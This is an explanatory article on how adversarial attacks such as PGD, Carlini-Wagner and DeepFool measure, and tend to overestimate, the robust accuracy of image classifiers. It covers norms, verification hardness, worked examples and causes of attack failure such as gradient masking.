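# Measuring how far adversarial attacks overestimate the robust accuracy of classifiers

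## Robust accuracy and what an attack can tell about it

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Many networks that label ordinary pictures well will switch to a wrong label after a change to the pixels that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example, and an algorithm that searches for one an adversarial attack. Attacks are also the usual way to measure robustness. A tester runs an attack on every image in a test set and reports the share that keep their correct label. That share depends on the attack as well as the classifier, and a poor search makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Testers can measure how far each attack overestimates robustness by running several attacks on the same classifier and comparing the results.

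### Images, norms and adversarial examples

An image is represented as a vector x of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. The classifier uses x to compute a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The true label y is the class the image belongs to.

A perturbation δ is a vector, the same length as x, that an attack adds to x. Its size depends on the norm used. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or the straight-line distance. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute entry, so bounding it limits how far each value can move but not how many values can move. The perturbation budget, epsilon or ε, is the largest size allowed, and the norm ball of radius ε around x contains every input within distance ε of x. An adversarial example is an input in that ball, with all its values still between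 0 and 1, that the classifier labels incorrectly.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. For this dataset, *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, sets the budget ε at 8/255 in the l-infinity norm and 0.5 in the l2 norm. These thresholds are small enough that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and an image file stores each number as a whole level from 0 to 255. With ε = 8/255, an attack can move each number up or down by as much as 8 levels, independently of the others, so a mid-grey value of 128 can end anywhere from 120 to 136.

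If every value moves the full 8 levels, the l2 norm of the change is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. An l2 budget of 0.5 lets an attack shift a single value by 127 levels, which the l-infinity budget forbids. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and ε. Some papers give ε on the 0–255 scale, so "ε = 8" and "ε = 8/255" can stand for the same budget.

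### Robust accuracy and the minimal perturbation

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. The minimal perturbation of an input, δ*(x), is the smallest change, in the stated norm, that makes the classifier err on it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define robust accuracy through the minimal perturbation:

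ρ(ε) = (number of test inputs with ‖δ*(x)‖ > ε) / (number of all test inputs)

The two definitions agree. If the classifier mislabels x, the input fails under both definitions at every budget, because the ball always contains x itself and the minimal perturbation is zero. If the classifier labels x correctly and the minimal perturbation has size ε or less, that perturbation is an allowed change that causes an error. If its size is greater than ε, no change inside the ball can cause an error, because that change would be smaller than the minimal perturbation. Robust accuracy is therefore the fraction of inputs that are labeled correctly and whose minimal perturbation exceeds the budget. It equals ordinary accuracy at ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows. Its plot against ε is called the robustness curve.

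Suppose a test set has five images with minimal l-infinity perturbations of 0, 3, 6, 10 and 20 levels. At a budget of 8 levels, only the last two are still classified correctly under every allowed perturbation, so robust accuracy is 40%.

Papers often report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy, and its denominator varies. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks, divides by all test inputs, so robust accuracy is one minus the success rate. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) divides by the inputs that were classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a classifier has 80% ordinary accuracy and an attack fools it on half of the images it classified correctly. Its robust accuracy is 40%, but the success rate is 60% by the first convention and 50% by the second. Subtracting the 50% from 100% overstates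 robust accuracy by ten points, in addition to any overestimate caused by a weak attack.

### Why the error runs in one direction

When an attack succeeds on an image, it produces an adversarial example, which proves that the image is vulnerable. Anyone can check that the example lies within ε of the original, has legal pixel values, and is misclassified. A failed attack shows only that one search, with its particular settings, found no adversarial example. The images that survive an attack therefore include all the truly robust ones plus any whose adversarial examples the attack missed, so the surviving share is an upper bound on robust accuracy. For example, if an attack on the five images above finds the 3-level perturbation but misses the 6-level one, the measured robust accuracy is 60%, while the true value is 40%.

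At ε = 255/255, the l-infinity ball around any image contains every possible image, including those the classifier labels differently, so robust accuracy must be zero. Yet *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that an iterative gradient attack left a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, with 16% accuracy at this budget. The paper attributes the attack's failure to gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the classifier's gradients are useless for finding them.

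A larger test set reduces sampling error but not the error from using a weak attack. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out that ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, whereas loss under a particular attack can only underestimate the true adversarial risk. They call the difference between true and measured risk the classifier's "obscurity" to that attack.

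If two attacks are run on the same classifier with the same inputs and budget, and both give valid figures, then both figures are at or above the true robust accuracy. The lower one is closer to it, so there is no reason to average them. A figure is not valid if it counts perturbations that exceed the budget, because those successes do not bound robust accuracy. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) had to correct an earlier version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* because a bug had produced perturbations ten times larger than the budget. With the bug removed, their attacks still cut the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11% at 8/255.

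Overestimates of robust accuracy lead researchers to build on defences that do not work and to rank defences wrongly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing a defence are soon shown to be wrong, and attributed this in large part to the difficulty of evaluating defences. The comparison by Uesato and colleagues includes an example of a wrong ranking. PixelDefend, which cleans up an image before classifying it, had a robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 under the original evaluation, against 47% for adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples. Under stronger attacks, PixelDefend fell below 10%.

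### Exact answers and certificates

An exact value of robust accuracy would show how far an attack overestimates it, but that value is hard to compute. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t. They showed that deciding whether some permitted input leads to a given kind of output is NP-complete, by encoding 3-SAT in a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables makes every clause in a list true, where each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or".

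Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and let 1 − x stand for the negation of x. For a clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. Adding up these outputs over n clauses gives n only when every clause holds. A method that could always tell whether some input drives the sum to n would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem. Further ReLU units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1, so that no in-between value can cheat.

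Marro and Lombardi (2023) extended the result to attacks in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. For ReLU classifiers, deciding whether the l-infinity ball around an input contains a point with a different label is NP-complete, and proving that it contains none is coNP-complete. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm settles every such case in polynomial time. The two results also parallel the one-sided error of attacks. An adversarial example is a short proof of vulnerability that one pass through the network confirms, but robustness probably has no comparably short proof in general.

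*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that deciding whether some allowed input produces an allowed output is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, so size and depth are not the only sources of difficulty. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), adds a bound on the size of the solution, which the original argument for membership in NP had left out. All these results concern the worst case. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose networks to suit their proof, however unlikely such networks are in practice, and exact solvers do solve the problem for some small networks. The difficulty still appears in practice because each ReLU is either on or off, so a method that tries the combinations one by one may face 2ⁿ cases for n units.

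Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, distinguish complete verifiers, which decide every input if given enough time, from incomplete ones, which reason about a larger set of outputs than the ball can produce. Incomplete verifiers are less exact but faster. Interval bound propagation is a simple incomplete method. It starts with the lowest and highest value each pixel can take inside the ball and computes lower and upper bounds for every unit, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the true class's logit exceeds the upper bound on every other class's logit, the ball contains no adversarial example. The intervals are usually too wide, so the method fails to certify many robust inputs. The certified share of the test set is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, which lies between that share and the accuracy measured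 under attack.

How much this tells depends on the network. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, applied a verifier and AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, to two CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255:

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified (lower bound) | AutoAttack (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to be certifiable | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |
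| Adversarially trained | 73.55% | about 0% | 41.99% |

The bounds for the certifiable network are less than one percentage point apart, so no attack can push the figure much further down. For the adversarially trained network they are almost 42 points apart, though the lower bound of "about 0%" rests on only ten images, none of which the verifier could settle within 1,000 seconds each. The bounds do not determine which of the two networks is more robust. Most networks that people want to compare also have a wide gap between their bounds, so the quality of the estimate depends on the quality of the attack.

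Certificates and attack results can also be wrong in different ways. Jung and Szyller point out that one adversarial example inside a certified radius refutes the certificate, while a reported robust accuracy already allows for failures, so no single example refutes it. This is true if the figure records what a particular attack achieved. If the figure is read as the true robust accuracy on a fixed test set, a single new adversarial example for an image counted as robust does prove it wrong, though on 10,000 images the correction is only 0.01 percentage points. They add that a statement such as 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 is an average, which hides the most easily fooled inputs.

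### Attacks that return a verdict and attacks that return a distance

The two ways of writing robust accuracy correspond to two families of attack. For each image, a fixed-budget attack searches a ball of given radius for an adversarial example and returns success or failure. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification and returns its size. Of the three baselines common in this literature, PGD is a fixed-budget attack, and Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool are minimum-norm attacks.

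The two kinds of attack produce a robustness curve in different ways. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) had to run PGD again for every ε. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool needed only one run each, because they could count afterwards how many of the distances exceeded each ε. A distance that a minimum-norm attack returns is never smaller than the minimal perturbation, so the curve from these distances lies on or above the true one at every budget. If an attack returns 9 levels for an image whose minimal perturbation is 6, the tester correctly counts the image as not robust at a budget of 10 but wrongly counts it as robust at a budget of 8.

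A fixed-budget attack can also be used to estimate the minimal perturbation, by running it repeatedly to find the smallest ε at which it succeeds. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports doing this with PGD and binary search on ten images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, the certified lower bounds on the minimal perturbation were 1.5 to 2 times smaller than PGD's upper bounds. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they were 1.5 to 5 times smaller for networks with normal or adversarial training. Either a weak attack or a loose certificate could produce such a ratio.

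A high robust accuracy may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, as Scionis and colleagues note. Evaluators can judge a classifier by running any or all attacks and keeping the lowest valid figure, but to judge an attack they must hold the classifier, the inputs and the budget fixed and measure how far that attack's figure lies above the true robust accuracy. The true value is seldom known, so Cinà and colleagues instead use as a reference the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks they tested found for each image. This reference is an upper bound on the true minimum perturbation, so the distance to it can understate an attack's error but never exaggerate it.

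## Running PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool

All three baselines use gradients of the network's outputs with respect to the pixels, which measure how an output responds to a small change in each pixel value. A forward pass computes the logits, and a backward pass then computes a gradient. Testers count each pass as one query and compare attacks by how many queries they use.

### PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated an attack as a maximisation problem: among all inputs in the norm ball around x, find the one with the highest loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true label. The network computes probabilities from logits with the softmax function, which exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, climbs this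 loss in small steps. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss.) For an image x with label y and a budget ε, it works as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point x₀ in the norm ball.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current point xₜ.
3. Take a step of size α. In the l-infinity norm, move to xₜ + α·sign(g). In the l2 norm, move to xₜ + α·g/‖g‖₂.
4. Project the result back into the ball and into the range from 0 to 1.
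5. Return to step 2 until the classifier errs or the iterations run out.

A small move v changes the loss by about g·v, and both versions of step 3 use the move of fixed size that maximizes this product, as given in *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022). In l-infinity, every entry can move by the full α, so each should move in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. In l2, the best move is in the direction of the gradient. Neither step depends on the gradient's length, so a tiny nonzero gradient produces as long a step as a large one.

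The projection also depends on the norm, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) treats the step and projection together for each norm. For l-infinity, the attack clips each entry of the perturbation δ to between −ε and ε. For l2, it multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ if δ is longer than ε. Clipping the pixel values to between 0 and 1 afterwards keeps the point inside the ball, because the original values are already in that range and clipping only moves the new values closer to them.

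The user chooses the step size, the number of iterations, the number of restarts and the loss. The right number of iterations depends on the step size. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against 7 steps of 2 levels, with a budget ε of 8 levels. Seven such steps move a pixel value by at most 14 levels, but the ball is 16 levels wide, so a run that starts at one side cannot reach the other. With 20 steps of the same size, accuracy under attack fell from 50.0% to 45.8%. A common rule sets the step size α to ε/4, which lets a run cross the ball in eight steps.

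Restarts matter because different starting points lead to different local maxima of the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the maxima were far apart but had very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better ones. Restarts still helped, since an image counts as fooled if any run succeeds. Their MNIST network's accuracy was 93.2% after a single run of 40 steps, 90.4% after 20 runs of 40 steps, and 89.3% after 20 runs of 100 steps. The last attack used 50 times as many gradient steps as the first.

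Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, so a full attack takes 2 × iterations × restarts queries per image and perturbation budget. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) followed the usual advice of allowing 1,000 iterations. Nearly all the computation goes to images on which the attack never succeeds. On one CIFAR-10 network, PGD succeeded on 2,392 images after about three iterations each and failed on 5,961 images after all 1,000. The failed attacks accounted for more than 99.8% of the 5.97 million iterations.

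Two stopping rules save iterations without changing the measured robust accuracy. The first is to stop as soon as the attack succeeds. Doldo and colleagues found that the PGD code in three popular attack libraries did not do this. They added a second rule, which is to stop when the attack returns to a point it has already visited, because PGD with a fixed step size and no randomness after the start would then repeat the same loop forever. On that CIFAR-10 network, the second rule cut the total to 215,905 iterations and left the measured robust accuracy at 59.61%. On two CIFAR-100 networks it saved less than 2%, because the attack rarely entered a loop within its 1,000 iterations.

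### Carlini-Wagner

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation that gives an image a chosen wrong label t. Gradient descent cannot work directly with the condition "the label is t", so they replaced it with a penalty. Their l2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where, with Zᵢ for the logit of class i,

f(x′) = max( largest Zᵢ(x′) over i ≠ t, minus Zₜ(x′); −κ ).

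The penalty measures how far class t's logit is below the largest other logit, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. The confidence κ sets how far t's logit must exceed the others before the penalty stops falling, and a tester who wants minimal perturbations sets it to 0. For an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do, the penalty becomes the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, with the same floor. Carlini and Wagner regard this version as less computationally demanding but often less accurate than attacking every wrong class separately and keeping the closest result. With ten classes, the separate attacks take nine times as much computation.

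Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. The attack ensures this by a change of variables:

x + δ = ½ (tanh(u) + 1).

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every u gives a valid image, so the optimiser can change u freely. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable.

The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the optimiser keeps the perturbation too short to reach the wrong label. If it is too large, the optimiser moves too fast towards the wrong label in its first steps and ends farther from x than necessary. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with longer perturbations. The attack therefore runs a binary search, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success, and keeps the closest adversarial example. The smallest c that worked gave a distance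 within 5% of the best over all values of c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven forms of the penalty on 1,000 MNIST cases and found large differences. With randomly chosen target classes, the logit margin always succeeded, at an average l2 distance of 3.47. The same margin computed from probabilities succeeded in only 44% of cases. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but at an average distance of 4.35. They attributed the weakness of such losses to the fixed c, because the gradient is tiny near the original image and grows steeply toward the boundary. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on.

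This objection to cross-entropy does not apply to PGD, which has no distance term to balance and ignores the gradient's length. Mądry and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD on their MNIST network with each loss. The Carlini-Wagner loss was slightly less effective, leaving 94.0% accuracy compared with 93.2% for cross-entropy.

The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists the user's settings for the Carlini-Wagner attack as the confidence, the learning rate, the number of search steps for c, the iterations per search step and the initial c. Carlini and Wagner used 20 search steps of 10,000 iterations, or 400,000 queries per image for one target class and one starting point. Many of these iterations are a safety margin, because in 92% of cases Adam came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 iterations. Fixing c removes the search and makes the attack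 much faster, but the distance then depends on how well that one value suits the image. Using more random starting points multiplies the number of queries.

Implementations of the attack also differ. The version in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), or ART, replaces Adam with gradient descent and a line search for the step size, and stops attacking an image when c passes an upper limit. Cinà and colleagues found code that computes the gradients of the two logits in the margin separately, which takes two backward passes when one is enough. A tester who reports only "Carlini-Wagner, 1,000 iterations" has therefore not specified the exact algorithm or how much compute it takes.

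The l-infinity version needs a different distance term, because gradient descent on only the largest entry of the perturbation alternates between two entries, shrinking one while the other grows. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalised every entry above a threshold τ. They started with τ = 1 and multiplied it by 0.9 each time the attack succeeded with all entries below τ. In all versions, they rounded the result to whole pixel levels before counting a success, because rounding can undo a very small perturbation. When rounding made the attack fail, they changed one pixel value at a time until the image fooled the network again.

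### DeepFool

For a linear classifier the minimal perturbation has an exact formula, and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built their attack on it. Suppose a two-class classifier decides by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. The inputs with f(x) = 0 form a flat boundary, and the shortest way to it is perpendicular:

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂², with length |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

A neural network's boundaries are curved. DeepFool replaces them with flat ones that match the logits and gradients at the current point, moves to the nearest, and repeats:

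1. For every class k other than the original prediction ŷ, compute the logit difference fₖ = Zₖ − Z_ŷ and its gradient wₖ at the current point.
2. Estimate the distance to each boundary as |fₖ| / ‖wₖ‖₂ and choose the class with the smallest.
3. Move by |fₖ| · wₖ / ‖wₖ‖₂² for that class.
4. Stop if the predicted label has changed. Otherwise return to step 1.

The perturbation is the sum of the moves. Because the moves tend to end exactly on a boundary, DeepFool multiplies their sum by 1 + η to cross it, with η = 0.02 in the original experiments. For the l-infinity norm, the estimated distance becomes |fₖ| / ‖wₖ‖₁, where ‖wₖ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of wₖ. The move then changes each pixel value by this distance in the direction of the sign of the corresponding entry of wₖ.

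Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. It stops at the first label change and does not try to shrink the perturbation afterwards. The published algorithm also does not keep pixel values between 0 and 1, so a tester has to clip the result and check that it still fools the classifier.

DeepFool has three settings: the overshoot η, the maximum number of iterations and the number of classes to consider. Each iteration needs a forward pass and, in a direct implementation, a backward pass for every class. On ordinary networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw the attack finish in fewer than three iterations, or at most about 33 passes with ten classes. On the CIFAR-10 networks of Cinà and colleagues, most of them defended, the l2 attack used 256 forward and 255 backward passes in the Foolbox library, and 269 forward and 1,341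 backward passes in ART.

| Attack | Main settings | Queries per image | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Step size, iterations, restarts, loss | 2 × iterations × restarts, for each budget | 1,000 iterations, one start: 2,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Search steps for c, initial c, iterations, learning rate, confidence | 2 × search steps × iterations, for all budgets | 20 × 10,000 iterations: 400,000 |
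| DeepFool | Overshoot, maximum iterations, classes considered | (1 + number of classes) × iterations, for all budgets | 3 iterations, ten classes: 33 |

### A linear example by hand

Take an image with two pixels and a classifier with two classes. Let the margin, meaning the logit of the true class minus the other logit, be

m(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5.

With w = (3, 4) and b = −2.5, the margin at the input x = (0.5, 0.5) is 1, and the classifier errs once the margin drops below 0. In l2, the margin falls fastest in the direction opposite to w, by ‖w‖₂ = 5 per unit of distance, so the boundary is 1/5 = 0.2 away. In l-infinity, both pixels can move by the full amount, which lowers the margin by 3 + 4 = 7 per unit, so the boundary is 1/7, or about 0.143, away.

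DeepFool finds both distances in one iteration. Its l2 move is −(1/25)·(3, 4) = (−0.12, −0.16), which has length 0.2 and leads to (0.38, 0.34), where the margin is 0. The overshoot lengthens the perturbation to 0.204 and brings the margin to −0.02. In l-infinity, the attack lowers both pixels by 1/7, or by 0.146 with the overshoot.

PGD needs a budget ε. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is −w/(1 + eᵐ), or about (−0.81, −1.08) at x. Only its length depends on the margin m, so the l-infinity step always lowers both pixels. With ε = 0.15, α = ε/4 = 0.0375 and a start at x itself, each step lowers the margin by 7 × 0.0375 = 0.2625. The margin goes from 1 to 0.7375, 0.475, 0.2125 and then −0.05, so the attack succeeds at the fourth step. With ε = 0.14, the attack ends in the corner of the ball at (0.36, 0.36), where the margin is still 0.02. The reported failure is correct because the ball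 contains no adversarial example. A random start changes only the number of steps.

In l2, PGD moves in the direction (−0.6, −0.8). Starting from x, it succeeds with a budget of 0.25, which lowers the margin to 1 − 5 × 0.25 = −0.25, and fails with a budget of 0.19, which lowers the margin only to 0.05.

For Carlini-Wagner, consider a perturbation of length s in the direction opposite to w. With κ = 0, the attack minimises

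s² + c · max(1 − 5s, 0).

Before the boundary, this function has slope 2s − 5c. If c is below 0.08, the minimum lies at s = 2.5c, short of the boundary. With c = 0.04, the attack stops at s = 0.1 with a margin of 0.5 and fails. If c is 0.08 or more, the minimum lies at s = 0.2, on the boundary. A search that tries c = 0.04, 0.16 and 0.1 fails at the first value and finds a distance of 0.2 at the other two. An actual run steps back and forth across the boundary and records a distance slightly above 0.2.

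All three attacks succeed here because the gradient has the same direction everywhere and the only boundary is flat. PGD cannot get stuck in an inferior local maximum, DeepFool's linear approximation is exact, and a single value of c suits the whole path in Carlini-Wagner. In a neural network, gradients can change direction or vanish between the image and the boundary, and then each attack can miss an adversarial example that exists.

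### Turning verdicts into distances and distances into verdicts

Rerunning PGD for every budget on a robustness curve takes a lot of computation. With their heaviest settings, 40 iterations and 10,000 restarts, Croce and colleagues needed up to 400,000 PGD iterations per image at each of five budgets, or 2 million in all. Carlini-Wagner, with 40 search steps of 10,000 iterations, needed up to 400,000 iterations per image to cover all five budgets. A tester can avoid some of PGD's computation by starting with the smallest budget and skipping images already fooled, since an adversarial example found at one budget is also valid at every larger one.

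A tester who computes robust accuracy from the distances a minimum-norm attack returns must include the images on which the attack failed. Suppose an l2 attack returns 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 for three images, finds nothing for a fourth, and the classifier mislabels a fifth from the start. The fourth image counts as robust at every budget ε, and the fifth has distance 0. Measured robust accuracy is then 3/5 = 60% at ε = 0.3 and 2/5 = 40% at ε = 0.5. Leaving out the fourth image would give 50% and 25%, which would no longer be upper bounds on the true robust accuracy.

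Average distances have a similar flaw. When an attack failed on some images, Carlini and Wagner averaged over its successes only, so an attack that fails on the hardest images can have a smaller average than one that succeeds on every image. Many papers instead use the median, which is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images and is only one point on the robustness curve.

The attack must also use the same norm as the robustness measurement. In the linear example, the best l2 perturbation is (−0.12, −0.16). Its largest entry, 0.16 in absolute value, is a valid but loose upper bound on the l-infinity distance, because lowering both pixels by 0.143 reaches the boundary. A tester who relied on that bound would wrongly count the image as robust at ε = 0.15.

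A line search over ε turns PGD into a minimum-norm attack. Cinà and colleagues started at a budget of 1/255 in l-infinity, or 1 in l2, and doubled it after a failed attack or halved it after a successful one. Once they had both a failure and a success, they repeatedly tried the midpoint between the largest failed budget and the smallest successful one. They allowed ten runs per image within a total of 2,000 queries, which leaves about 100 iterations per run.

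On the linear example in l-infinity, PGD started at x fails at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels and succeeds at 64. In the three remaining runs, it succeeds at 48 and 40 and fails at 36. The search returns 40 levels, which is 10% more than the true distance of 255/7, or about 36.4. PGD gave the correct result at every level tested, and the estimate is too large only because the search ran out of runs. Two more runs would reduce it to 37.

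The search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget will also succeed at every larger one. An adversarial example within one budget is also within any larger budget, but PGD may fail to find one at a large ε even when it would succeed at a smaller ε. If PGD fails at a budget where an adversarial example exists, the search moves to larger budgets, and the final distance can be well above the minimum.

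Before the benchmark existed, Carlini and Wagner already used this procedure, searching for the smallest successful ε for each image when they compared their attack with an iterated sign-gradient method, a forerunner of PGD. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had instead used one ε for the whole test set when they tested the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single sign step of size ε. They chose the smallest ε that fooled the classifier on 90% of the images. This makes the fast gradient sign method look worse, because most images then receive a larger perturbation than is needed to misclassify them.

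### How the three became baselines

DeepFool was the first of the three attacks, and it made estimating minimal perturbations practical on large networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image, while an earlier optimisation method took more than 50 seconds and found slightly larger perturbations. On ImageNet networks, DeepFool took less than a second per image.

Carlini-Wagner is included because it broke defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner reached a 100% success rate against it. On their undefended CIFAR-10 network, their l2 attack changed images by an average l2 distance of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. They proposed that anyone with a new defence should at least test it against their attacks.

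PGD spread together with adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues used it both to train and to test their networks, and invited others to attack them. PGD is also short to write and easy to adapt, because any differentiable loss can replace cross-entropy. In 2019, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues named PGD and Carlini-Wagner as the two most important gradient-based attacks in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, usually considered the state of the art for l-infinity and l2 respectively. They counted DeepFool among the much weaker attacks. To make the comparison with Carlini-Wagner fair, they tried up to 96 combinations of its settings, so a proper baseline can take a lot of work.

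PGD is still a default first test. Doldo and colleagues recommend running it before slower attacks, so that those attacks only have to run on the images where PGD failed to fool the classifier. In their 2025 experiments, robust accuracy measured with PGD was within 3 percentage points of the result from RobustBench's more compute-intensive set of attacks on CIFAR-10, and within 7 points on CIFAR-100. A 7-point gap is enough to change the order of a leaderboard, so PGD alone can't reliably rank classifiers with similar robust accuracy.

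The complete Carlini-Wagner attack takes a lot of computation for routine use, but its logit margin has become a standard loss in other attacks, including the one Brendel and colleagues proposed. DeepFool provides a quick first estimate and starting points for other attacks. An earlier version of the attack by Croce and colleagues began from DeepFool's adversarial examples and then looked for closer ones. AutoAttack, which Melis and colleagues used for their 2026 results, draws on all three methods. Two of its four attacks are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a rescaled logit margin as its loss. A third moves towards a linearised boundary, much as DeepFool does.

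## Why an attack misses adversarial examples inside the ball

All three baselines can fail to find an adversarial example that exists inside the norm ball. The cause may be the classifier, the attack's settings or the attack's code. Most of these problems produce signs that a tester can check for. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) presents six automatic tests for such signs, called indicators, and a fix for each.

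### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a classifier has two classes and an attack can change an image in only one direction, by a shift s between −1 and 1, so that ε = 1. The margin between the true class's logit and the other is

m(s) = 1 for s ≤ 0.5,
m(s) = 1 − 4(s − 0.5) for s > 0.5.

The margin reaches zero at s = 0.75. Every shift between 0.75 and 1 gives an adversarial example, so the image is not robust at ε = 1.

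PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner all fail at the input, s = 0, because the margin's gradient is zero there. PGD in the l-infinity norm adds α·sign(0) = 0 at each step, so it stays at the input however many iterations it runs. DeepFool divides the margin by the length of the gradient, which is zero, so its step is undefined. In Carlini-Wagner, the distance term and the penalty both have zero gradient at the input, so the search doesn't move for any value of c.

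A uniform random start in [−1, 1] has a 25% chance of landing above 0.5. From there, PGD follows the slope to the boundary, unless it started beyond it. The other 75% of starts land on the flat part and stay there. If every image in a test set behaved like this one, running PGD from a single random start per image would give a robust accuracy of about 75%, although the true value is 0%.

### Zero gradients and saturated loss

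Ordinary training can cause gradient masking through the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the true class. The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is the vector of class probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. If the network is so confident that p rounds to 1, the two vectors are equal and the gradient is exactly zero, even though changing the pixels would still change the logits.

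*Busting the Paper Ballot* traces this fault in networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one image, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The second class's probability was about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which is below the smallest number that the 32-bit format stores at full precision, and the computation returned 0. The gradient at the logits was therefore (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0), which made the gradient at every pixel zero. A similar-looking image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 had a second-class probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ and a nonzero gradient.

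For a ResNet-20 trained on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, the gradient at the first PGD step was zero on all 1,000 images tested. APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, left this network with 100% accuracy at a budget of 255/255 when it used cross-entropy as the loss. With the logit margin instead, the same attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

The ballot paper presents this as the first observation of gradient masking in networks without a defence, but Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, had already found it in many ordinarily trained networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, many of the images that survived an attack had a loss below 10⁻⁸. They fixed this by targeting the second most likely class, which makes the loss large again. On another CIFAR-10 network, at 4/255, this cut the accuracy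 under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10% with the same number of random starts. Under the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), accuracy fell from 28.66% to 9.93%.

Large weights inflate the logits and make saturation more likely, so the error differs between networks and can distort comparisons. Lee and Chandrakasan compared networks of different widths under PGD with an l2 budget of 1.0. The widest network had 16 times as many units per layer as the narrowest and seemed 10.14 percentage points more robust. After they corrected for saturation and for kinks in the network's functions, the advantage fell to 0.41 points.

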